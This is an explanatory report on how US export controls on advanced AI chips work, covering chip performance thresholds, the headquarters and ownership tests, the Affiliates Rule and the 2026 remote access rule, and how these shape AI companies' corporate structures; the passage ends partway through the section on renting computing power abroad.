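# How export controls shape AI companies' international structure and access to computing power

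## How export controls work and why they matter to AI companies

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial and dual-use items. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced its first controls on AI chips, which covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and items bound for supercomputers in China.

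A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised those controls. It again argued that AI models trained on such chips can help a country design and use advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

Export controls affect more of an AI company's work than buying chips. A company may buy processors that an American firm designed and a Taiwanese one made, install them in a rented building in Malaysia, hire engineers from a dozen countries and keep copies of its model on three continents. Any of those steps can require a license, often depending on who owns the company and where that owner has its headquarters. The rules therefore affect where a developer sets up subsidiaries and which company buys the servers.

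### The four questions

An exporter first checks whether US law covers the item. In *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some goods made abroad. Items subject to the EAR do not always need a license. Published software and technology mostly fall outside the EAR, so a researcher who posts a paper or ordinary code publicly online needs no license.

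For items that are subject to the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Part 732*, tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (BIS has a fifth question too, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project.)

For export control purposes, an item is classified by its place on the Commerce Control List. Entries have codes such as 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. A first digit of 4 means computers, and the letters D and E mean software and technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99.

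The item's destination then determines whether its classification triggers a license requirement. For most goods, the exporter looks up the reason for control and the country on a chart, and an X in the cell means a license is required. Advanced chips have separate destination rules, which since 2023 have required a license for most countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the arms-embargo group that includes China. In November 2026, BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain US-related or preapproved parties, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

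Exporters assess who will receive an export partly by checking names against lists, most importantly the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a license. For advanced chips, they also apply the headquarters test, which treats a company according to where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

An item that could otherwise be exported freely may need a license because of how the recipient will use it. For example, a company can ordinarily sell a network cable to China without a license, but it may need one if it learns that the buyer is using the cable to wire a supercomputer.

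The country chart and the destination rules for chips cover only items on the control list. The restrictions on recipients and uses, and the embargoes on countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, can apply to anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. License exceptions, the standing permissions described below, can lift a requirement based on an item's classification and destination, but generally not one based on its recipient or use. A company that has found an exception for its chip therefore still has to check who will receive the chip and how it will be used.

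### Exports, licenses and knowledge

An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. Flying a server from California to Malaysia is an export, and so is sending controlled chip-design files to an office in London. BIS does not count unclassified software and technology that a company sends or stores abroad under end-to-end encryption, as long as the encryption meets a set standard and the company does not intentionally store the data in a D:5 country.

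US export law still applies to an item after it arrives abroad. If the Malaysian buyer resells the server to an Indonesian company, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the buyer hands it to a second Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, and which can happen without anyone moving the server.

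A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip team in San Francisco includes a Chinese citizen on a work visa, showing that engineer a controlled design document on a shared screen is a deemed export to China. It would not be one if the engineer held a green card, because lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

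A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction, and exporters know roughly how BIS is likely to decide before they apply. For example, until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would deny an application to ship Nvidia's H200 chip to a Chinese cloud company. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that BIS's conditions on US supply and on independent testing in the United States are met.

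A license exception lets a seller export a product without applying for a license, provided the sale meets certain conditions. For example, a high-end gaming card can be powerful enough to count as an advanced chip even though its maker didn't intend it for data centers. Under Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a seller can send such a card to China after notifying BIS. A related exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers some other destinations and requires no notice. BIS separated the two exceptions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

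Many of the restrictions apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden recipient or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the EAR's list of definitions, gives the word a broader meaning than its everyday one. It includes awareness that such a recipient or use is highly probable, which BIS can infer if the exporter consciously disregards or willfully avoids facts. A distributor in Singapore could not protect itself by declining to ask questions if, for example, a new customer founded two months ago ordered 2,000 AI chips for delivery to a freight forwarder and would not say which data center they were for.

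### How BIS measures a chip

Entry 3A090 on the control list covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Some products listed under other entries, such as encryption equipment, take a code ending in ".z" when they contain such a chip, and the chip rules then apply to them as well.

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The text of 3A090, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives the formula:

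TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers customarily count this as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. When a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

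Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, makes a good worked example because the obvious calculation gives the wrong answer. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers on the SXM version, the one for large servers, with an asterisk. An early datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), explains the asterisk: the figure assumes "sparsity", and without it the chip runs at half the speed. Sparsity exploits regular patterns of zeros in a neural network and, as NVIDIA puts it elsewhere, doubles the standard rate. BIS counts only the standard ("dense") rate. That leaves 1,979 trillion operations a second, which already includes the factor of 2, so:

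TPP = 1,979 × 8 = about 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result, since the chip is half as fast on numbers twice as long. Multiplying the headline number by 8 without first halving it to exclude sparsity would give 31,664. TPP also depends on the version of the chip. The datasheet *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, hosted by the hardware vendor PNY, lists 3,026 trillion operations with sparsity for an H100 on a plug-in card. Halving that and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 12,104.

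Both are far above the threshold. A data center chip falls under 3A090.a, the part of the entry for the most powerful chips, if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also falls there if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimeters. Part 3A090.b covers some weaker data center chips.

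TPP is a poor measure of how useful a chip is for any particular job, partly because it leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which helps a great deal in running large models. BIS has partly made up for this with a separate control on high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c.

For a group of chips, BIS adds up the TPP of each chip to get the "aggregate TPP". The remote access rule of November 2026, which restricts chip sales to data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. According to National Law Review (2026), it takes 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s to pass that level.

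### How US law reaches chips made abroad

PNY's datasheet also lists the H100 as made with a process from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Even if a buyer had H100s shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, US law would still cover them because of the foreign direct product rule.

BIS keeps about ten versions of this rule, for targets as different as Iran and satellite parts. Under the version for AI chips, the product must be a chip or computer on the list, such as one under 3A090 or 4A090, or technology for developing or making one. It must also have an American link, which can take either of two forms. The product may be the "direct product" of certain technology or software subject to the EAR, such as chip-design software. Or it may come from a plant where at least one essential piece of equipment, which can be testing equipment, is itself the direct product of American technology or software.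 In the August 2026 text, the rule applied to chips bound for any country.

If the rule covers a chip, the same four questions apply as for a chip exported from California. BIS extended this approach to chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

The same rule covers chips that a Chinese company designs and orders from a foreign factory. A factory cannot easily tell what a customer's design can do, and the customer may have reason to understate it. In January 2025 BIS therefore told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any chip made on an advanced process falls under 3A090.a. They can rebut the presumption with, for example, a performance statement from a BIS-approved designer, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Holland & Knight reports that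 BIS narrowed these options for rebuttal in November 2026.

A foreign-made server is also subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few heavily embargoed countries. Servers built around AI chips will rarely fall below either threshold, and the remote access rule removes the allowance for servers that do when they are meant for the data centers it restricts.

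### The companies in the chain

Much of how export controls work in practice depends on corporate structure, so some terms need defining. A parent is a company that owns or controls another, and the ultimate parent is the one at the top. A subsidiary is a separate legal company under a parent. A branch is the same company operating in another place, with no separate legal existence. Affiliates are usually companies under common ownership or control, but each rule sets its own definition. BIS set the threshold at 50 percent ownership in the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies they own. It suspended the rule within six weeks (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A joint venture is a company that two or more others own together, so it can have both an American and a Chinese shareholder.

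Sending a chip to a company's own foreign branch or subsidiary is an export, just like sending it to an unrelated company. The rules also differ in how they define a foreign company. A company incorporated in the United States but wholly owned by a Chinese group is not a foreign person under the deemed export rules, but it counts as Chinese under the headquarters test.

Other roles come from the data center business. The chip owner has title to the servers. The data center landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and often never handles the chips. The cloud provider sells computing time to customers, on its own chips or someone else's. Large American cloud companies often fill all these roles, but abroad, different companies often fill them. In the hypothetical chain below, each role belongs to a separate company.

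| Role | Company in the example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | American company in California | Servers with H100 chips, to the chip owner |
| Chip owner | Malaysian company that buys the servers | Use of the servers, to the cloud provider |
| Data center landlord | Malaysian property company | Space, power and cooling, to the chip owner |
| Cloud provider | Singaporean company | Computing time over a network, to the developer's subsidiary |
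| AI developer's subsidiary | Singaporean company that trains the model | A finished model, to its parent |
| Ultimate parent | AI company with headquarters in Beijing | Money and instructions, to its subsidiary |

The hardware in this chain crosses a border only once, when it goes from the seller to the chip owner, and it stops in Malaysia. The seller still has reasons to check whether it needs a license. The item is on the control list, and Malaysia has been a license destination since November 2026, unless an exception for US-related parties applies. The seller also needs a license if the cloud provider gives the Singaporean subsidiary more than 12 million aggregate TPP, because the subsidiary's parent is in Beijing. The seller has no contract with that parent and may never have heard of it.

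### Training a model, running it and holding its weights

The people in this chain do different things with the chips, and the law treats them differently.

Training, in which a developer builds a model from data, can occupy thousands of chips for months. The legal questions are who bought the hardware, where it is located, and who controls the computing time on it. When a developer rents computing time, the cloud provider transfers no controlled item to it, so for years it was unclear whether a rule about shipments applied to renting. BIS addressed this question with the remote access rule.

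Running a model also takes chips, but the developer is usually doing it to supply a service to customers. A bank in Jakarta that sends questions to a model in Malaysia gets back text, not a chip or a copy of the model, and serving one customer may take little computing. The relevant questions then become whom the data center serves and how much of its capacity they use.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are stored as a file. Sending that file from California to Singapore is an export under the EAR because it is a transmission abroad, even if the chips that produced it stay where they are. Anyone with a copy can run the model on any sufficiently capable hardware, including hardware that no American company sold. In January 2025 BIS created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also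 set up a worldwide licensing scheme for chips with three tiers of countries, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Another law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), gives May 15, 2025 as the date from which companies were to comply. BIS never enforced the rule, and it removed 4E091 in November 2026. A company can now face strict rules on its chips and much looser ones on the model it made with them.

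### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips and on computers that contain them |
| November 17, 2023 | BIS's revised chip thresholds, wider country list and headquarters test take effect |
| April 4, 2024 | BIS splits the NAC and ACA license exceptions |
| December 5, 2024 | BIS publishes new foreign direct product rules and controls on high-bandwidth memory |
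| January 13, 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due from May 15 (Hogan Lovells) |
| January 16, 2025 | BIS publishes due diligence rules for chip factories and packaging companies |
| September 30, 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule |
| November 10, 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review |
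| November 19, 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight) |

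## How the law decides which country an AI company belongs to

A company can be incorporated in one country, managed from a second and owned from a third. When it buys AI chips, the country that US rules assign it to can determine whether the sale needs a license and how likely BIS is to grant one. The rules use four tests to assign a country, sometimes two in the same rule, so the same company can be Malaysian under one test and Chinese under another.

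| Test | What the seller has to find out | Where US rules use it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | The country under whose law the company exists | Deemed exports; the Affiliates Rule, which leaves out US companies |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Where the company at the top of the chain has its headquarters | Sales of advanced chips; rented computing power; chip designers |
| Share of ownership | What percentage certain parties hold between them | The Affiliates Rule; parts of BIS's license review policy |
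| Control | Who can direct the company, whatever their stake | Labs that test chips bound for China; data centers' checks on customers |

A company's place of incorporation is easy to check because governments keep registers, but companies can 
change it easily, since a new company can take only days to set up. It also reveals little about who runs a business. Alibaba's parent company, like those of many Chinese internet groups, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but Alibaba is generally considered Chinese.

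Control is closest to what governments worry about, but it is the hardest of the four to establish from outside, since it can rest on a private shareholders' agreement or on who appoints the chief executive. US chip rules use it sparingly. For example, a lab must test H200s before they are exported to China, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, a lab doesn't qualify if an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country controls it.

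### The headquarters test

The first chip controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese group could in principle have a subsidiary in Singapore buy them for a data center there. BIS changed this in its October 2023 revision. From November 17, 2023, sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to any entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, regardless of where the entity itself was. D:5 has 22 members, including Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but China matters most for AI chips.

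The test also affects how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a license application. Under the 2023 revision, BIS presumed it would approve exports to destinations that require a license but are outside Macau and country group D:5, unless the buyer had a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In January 2026, a new rule opened the way for H200 sales to China but kept a presumption of denial for entities with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, including users located elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026). As a result, a Chinese group apparently has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia.

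When BIS extended its license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026, it exempted recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary can receive chips without a license, while a locally owned competitor needs one. The seller has to file monthly reports that name the parties and their ultimate parents, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

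BIS has also relied on the location of a company's headquarters in cases inside China. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) gives the example of a company in China, headquartered in the United States or an allied country, that wants a Chinese supplier to make parts for its chipmaking equipment. BIS answered that the supplier could deliver the parts under a standing permission because of where the company directing the work had its headquarters.

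### What "headquarters" and "ultimate parent" mean

Those FAQs repeatedly use the terms "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" without defining them. BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test, described below, doesn't define them either.

Most companies, such as Nvidia in California and Baidu in Beijing, have an obvious headquarters. But a company could have its registered office in the Cayman Islands, its chief executive in Singapore and 80 percent of its engineers in Shanghai. A seller could argue that any of the three places is the headquarters, though the argument for the Cayman Islands would be weak, because a rule about headquarters would add little if the registered office determined where a company was headquartered.

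The US Supreme Court addressed a similar question in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010). It held that a company's "principal place of business" is where its officers direct and coordinate its activities. This is normally the headquarters, but an office used only for board meetings doesn't qualify. The case was about which courts can hear a lawsuit, so it doesn't bind BIS. But it suggests that a seller should ask where executives actually make decisions, and that a nominal office in Singapore would offer little protection.

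The "ultimate parent" is clear when one company owns all of another, but less clear when ownership is divided. If the largest shareholder has 35 percent and nobody else has more than 5, the company may have no parent, or it may have one that controls it with a minority stake. In its November 2026 remote access rule, BIS included a note on what sellers should learn about a data center's customers, which refers to "direct or indirect ownership or control." Holland & Knight reads the note as extending "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. If that reading is right, a seller that has found the majority shareholder must still check whether someone else controls the company.

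### The dispute over whether the test lapsed

For about a year, it was unclear whether BIS was enforcing the headquarters test for the most powerful chips. The confusion began with where BIS had put the test in the regulations.

In 2023, BIS placed the headquarters test in section 744.23, among the restrictions on end users and end uses. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide license requirement, and BIS made the test for the most powerful chips and computers, the ".a" items, part of that requirement in section 742.6. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. These included the text that required a license to sell one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary. The test for weaker ".b" chips stayed in section 744.23. If the rules and the announcement are read literally, a seller needed a license for the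 weaker chips but perhaps not for the stronger ones.

BIS answered on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that sellers had needed a license all along. The headquarters requirement dated from 2023, so it was not one of the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. The promise not to enforce covered only buyers without a D:5 or Macau parent. BIS added that bona fide data center operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which BIS updated on June 17, confirmed that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

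Critics said that BIS had closed a loophole it had created itself. Reuters, in a report published by the South China Morning Post as *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, described a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier. According to a longer version of the report, Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), an unsigned paper stating that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington just before the guidance appeared. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been able to buy Blackwell chips without a license and had very likely done so at scale.

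Trump officials disputed to Bloomberg that there had been a loophole, and a BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). (Tech Times called it an 18-month gap, but the two BIS announcements were only about a year apart.) Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already imposed a license requirement on it by letter. Trade lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also called the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. China's Ministry of Commerce nevertheless accused the United States of abusing export controls.

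Nvidia's letter is good evidence about Nvidia but weaker evidence about other companies, because BIS can impose a license requirement on a company by notifying it individually. Such a notice doesn't automatically bind the server makers and distributors through which many AI chips reach their users. AMD, the other large American seller of AI chips, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

BIS has the stronger narrow legal argument, since the requirement never left the regulations and BIS had only promised not to enforce what was new. But a careful exporter could easily have read the May 2025 announcement differently, and BIS could have prevented the doubt by adding one sentence to it. Several law firms took the question seriously. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) refers to "industry confusion", and Baker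 McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* traces the guidance to questions from industry.

Past sales are still a risk for the companies that made them. BIS ended the guidance by pointing to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, which suggests that it regarded some of those sales as possible violations. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* warned that BIS could pursue sales to such subsidiaries under strict liability, without having to prove that the seller knew it was breaking the rule.

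The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the test no longer depends on a scheme that BIS isn't enforcing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a "lack of clarity" over parts of the AI Diffusion Rule from May 2025 until the rescission.

### Counting ownership under the Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test applies to every group based in China but covers only advanced chips and products containing them. The Entity List names particular companies, and its restrictions can cover ordinary goods as well.

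Under BIS's traditional "legally distinct" standard, a listed company's restrictions also applied to its branches, but not to its separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. BIS therefore had to keep adding subsidiaries to the list. For example, it listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 and six Inspur subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, two years later.

BIS wrote in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that listed companies could create new foreign companies faster than it could list them. Its Affiliates Rule therefore covers any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions. The rule also covers companies owned by military end users on a separate list and by some parties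 under Treasury sanctions.

The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, even if those companies are unrelated to each other. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a data center operator and another owns 20 percent, the total is 50 percent and the rule covers the operator, as National Law Review explains. If the second stake were 19 percent, the rule would not cover the operator.

According to Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025), the rule calculates ownership through a chain of companies as the Treasury already does, without multiplying the percentages. An intermediate company's holdings count in full if listed parties own at least half of it, and otherwise they don't count. In the table, X and Y are listed companies, A is an unlisted holding company, and C is the foreign company that wants to buy.

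| Who owns what | Stake in C that counts | Does the rule cover C? |
|---|---|---|
| X has 30% of C, and Y has 20% | 30 + 20 = 50% | Yes |
| X has 50% of A, and A has 50% of C | 50% | Yes |
| X has 49% of A, and A has 100% of C | 0% | No |
| X has 50% of A, A has 30% of C, and Y has 20% of C | 30 + 20 = 50% | Yes |
| X has 49% of A, A has 30% of C, and Y has 20% of C | 20% | No |

In economic terms, X owns 25 percent of C in the second row and 49 percent in the third, but the rule covers C only in the second. In the last two rows, moving a single percentage point of ownership one level up the chain changes the result, so anyone designing a corporate structure to avoid the rule would start with that kind of change.

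Control doesn't affect the calculation. Suppose X owns 49 percent of C, appoints most of its directors, chooses its chief executive and can veto its budget, while a passive fund with no ties to a listed company owns the other 51 percent. The rule doesn't cover C, even though X runs it in practice.

BIS knew about this weakness. It told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a "red flag" that calls for more checks before a sale. It also asked for comments on whether to lower the 50 percent threshold, and it can still list a company by name whatever the ownership share. A lower threshold would catch more of these structures, but exporters would have to trace many more small shareholdings. BIS chose 50 percent partly because companies already checked for that figure under Treasury sanctions.

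Even with a 50 percent threshold, checking ownership can be hard. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of its customer, but not how much, must find out, apply for a license or find an exception that applies. Liability is strict, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing that its customer is covered. Software that screens customers' names against government lists is not enough, because the rule also covers affiliates that aren't on those lists. The rule covers only foreign companies, so it doesn't apply to a company incorporated in the United States, even if a listed party owns all of it.

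The Affiliates Rule has been suspended since November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its October 2025 controls on rare earth minerals. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, and BIS extended the rule's suspension to match on the day it was due to expire. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027, and the legally distinct standard applies until then. BIS granted the extension without considering the public comments on the rule, which it is keeping for later rulemaking. The outcome in January therefore probably depends more on the trade talks than on how well the rule would work.

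### Limits that AI companies set themselves

Export law restricts who may buy advanced chips far more than who may use a finished model over the internet. Some developers have added their own limits.

In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would no longer serve companies whose ownership puts them under the control of a country where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the company operates and includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. Anthropic argued that these companies can face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services at home, and that some had used subsidiaries elsewhere to access its models.

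This test combines three of the four tests in the table at the start of the section: share of ownership, the owners' headquarters and, more loosely, control. It is broader than the Affiliates Rule because the owners don't have to be on any list, but its ownership threshold is slightly higher. If a listed Chinese company and a Singaporean company each own half of a joint venture, the venture meets BIS's threshold of "50 percent or more" but not Anthropic's "more than 50 percent". Anthropic could still refuse the venture as a customer on the ground that the Chinese partner controls it.

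OpenAI's best-known step against use of its models in China was based on location. In July 2024 it began blocking traffic to its developer service from countries where it doesn't offer that service. This block stops a programmer at a Shenzhen company from connecting directly, but it doesn't by itself stop the company's subsidiary in Singapore, the kind of customer Anthropic's ownership test was meant to exclude.

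### Chip designers and foreign factories

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips may design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. BIS presumes that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a. How easily the factory can rebut that presumption depends partly on whether the designer is "approved" by BIS or "authorized", a status with its own eligibility rules.

McGuire said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left a loophole here too in its May 2026 guidance. In his view, Taiwan's TSMC and other factories no longer had to make the extra checks meant to catch Chinese front companies. BIS evidently thought the factory rule was still in force, since in April 2026 it had moved the deadline for chip designers to apply for approval to December 31, 2026. The loophole may have arisen because classifying a chip as 3A090.a has little effect if the chip needs no license for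 its destination, so a front company with an address there could receive it.

The November 2026 rule addresses this by basing the license requirement on a chip's designer instead of its destination. A factory or packaging company now needs a license to ship or transfer certain 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. BIS also removed two of the ways to rebut the presumption for designers linked to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A designer is linked to a country if it is located there or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, and the factory has to check both. So neither way is available to a Chinese group's design office in Munich, because of its parent, or to a German company's design subsidiary in Singapore, because of its location.

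Companies from allied countries can also fail the test. To be authorized, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in BIS's groups A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies. Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israel, home to many chip designers, so an Israeli company without approved status faces immediate disruption.

### Four constructed companies

The table below compares the tests using fictional companies. In the ownership column, "listed" means that BIS has put the Chinese group on the Entity List.

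| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters of ultimate parent | Share that counts under the Affiliates Rule | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary that a group in Hangzhou owns outright | Malaysia | China | 100% if the group is listed, otherwise 0% | Hangzhou group |
| Cayman holding company that founders from China run from Singapore | Cayman Islands | Probably Singapore | 0% | The founders |
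| Malaysian joint venture, 51% American and 49% Chinese | Malaysia | Probably the United States | 49% if the Chinese partner is listed, otherwise 0% | Depends on the partners' agreement |
| Singaporean cloud company that a Chinese group has sold, keeping 10% | Singapore | Singapore | 10% if the group is listed, otherwise 0% | The new owners, unless contracts provide otherwise |

BIS had cases like the Malaysian subsidiary in mind in 2023. Sellers have needed a license to send it advanced chips since then, although BIS's enforcement was in doubt for part of that time. Malaysia has itself been a destination that requires a license since November 2026, but the headquarters test still affects the chance of getting one. BIS reviews applications under the new Malaysian requirement case by case, whereas its January 2026 policy was to presume denial for a buyer with a Chinese parent.

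For ordinary American goods, the subsidiary's position depends on the Entity List. If BIS has listed the Hangzhou group but not the subsidiary, the subsidiary can keep buying many products without a license while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, but it will need a license for them once the rule applies. The group could get under the rule's ownership threshold by selling 51 percent of the subsidiary to unconnected investors. It is unclear whether the group would still be the subsidiary's "ultimate parent" under the chip rules, especially if it kept the right to appoint the management.

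The Cayman company shows how much depends on the word "headquarters," which the rules don't define. The founders' Chinese citizenship can matter for deemed exports, but it is irrelevant to the headquarters test and the ownership count. If the founders live in Singapore and make their decisions there, the company has a good claim to be Singaporean. A seller would still need a license, because Singapore is now a destination that requires one, but the presumption of denial for Chinese groups shouldn't apply.

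If the founders keep most of the company's staff and management in Shanghai and fly to Singapore for board meetings, the company's claim to be Singaporean looks weak. BIS has not published a percentage of staff or number of executives that would decide the question. A founder who moved back to Shanghai could also make it harder for the company to rent cloud computing, because data centers are supposed to check whether anyone located in China controls a customer, whatever that person's citizenship. Manus, an AI agent company, moved from China to Singapore in 2025.

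With 51 percent of the joint venture, the American partner looks like its ultimate parent, so a seller could argue that the venture qualifies for the exemption for US-headquartered companies and needs no license. Even if BIS has listed the Chinese partner, its 49 percent stake is below the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent threshold. But if a second listed company bought 1 percent from the American partner, the two listed companies would together own 50 percent and the rule would cover the venture, even though the American partner still owned half.

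An even split would be harder to classify, because the venture would have two companies at the top and BIS has not explained which of them is the ultimate parent. BIS's ownership thresholds also differ. Its 2024 license review policy presumed approval for certain buyers headquartered in the United States or allied countries, as long as they were not "majority-owned" by a disqualifying owner, as Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) reports. A 50 percent stake isn't a majority, but it is enough for the Affiliates Rule. If the Chinese partner runs the venture day to day under a management contract, the seller has a red flag whether that partner owns 49 percent or 50.

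The Chinese group has sold 90 percent of its Singaporean cloud business to investors in Singapore, who appoint the board, so the spin-off seems to pass all four tests. Those tests concern who the buyer is. If the spin-off still sells most of its computing power to the Chinese group, the chip seller also has to ask who the chips are for.

BIS tried to address such arrangements in November 2026. The 2023 test applies to chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and BIS now maintains that this wording always covered more than direct sales to Chinese companies. In its view, a seller also needs a license if a Chinese company is the indirect purchaser or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS wants companies to disclose violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster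 calls BIS's claims about whether earlier deployments were legal "contestable". BIS also wants data centers to check who owns and controls their customers, so that companies can't avoid the new rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

Under BIS's reading of the 2023 test, a spin-off that sends 60 percent of its computing power to its former parent needs a license for new chips, even if its owners, managers and registered office are all in Singapore. At 40 percent, it doesn't need one under that test, assuming the former parent didn't buy the chips indirectly. The seller then has to work out how much computing power the 40 percent amounts to, because the remote access rule has a separate limit.

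## When renting computing power abroad needs a license

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat renting out a computer as an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company selling computing time does not ship or transmit "any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The customer sends in data and gets back results, but never receives the machine. Similarly, BIS allowed foreign customers to remotely use programs running on American servers, as long as they couldn't download the programs and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

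The advice was more than a decade old when the chip controls began in 2022, and it left a large gap in them. A company in Shanghai that couldn't legally buy an H100 could apparently rent the same chip in Malaysia.

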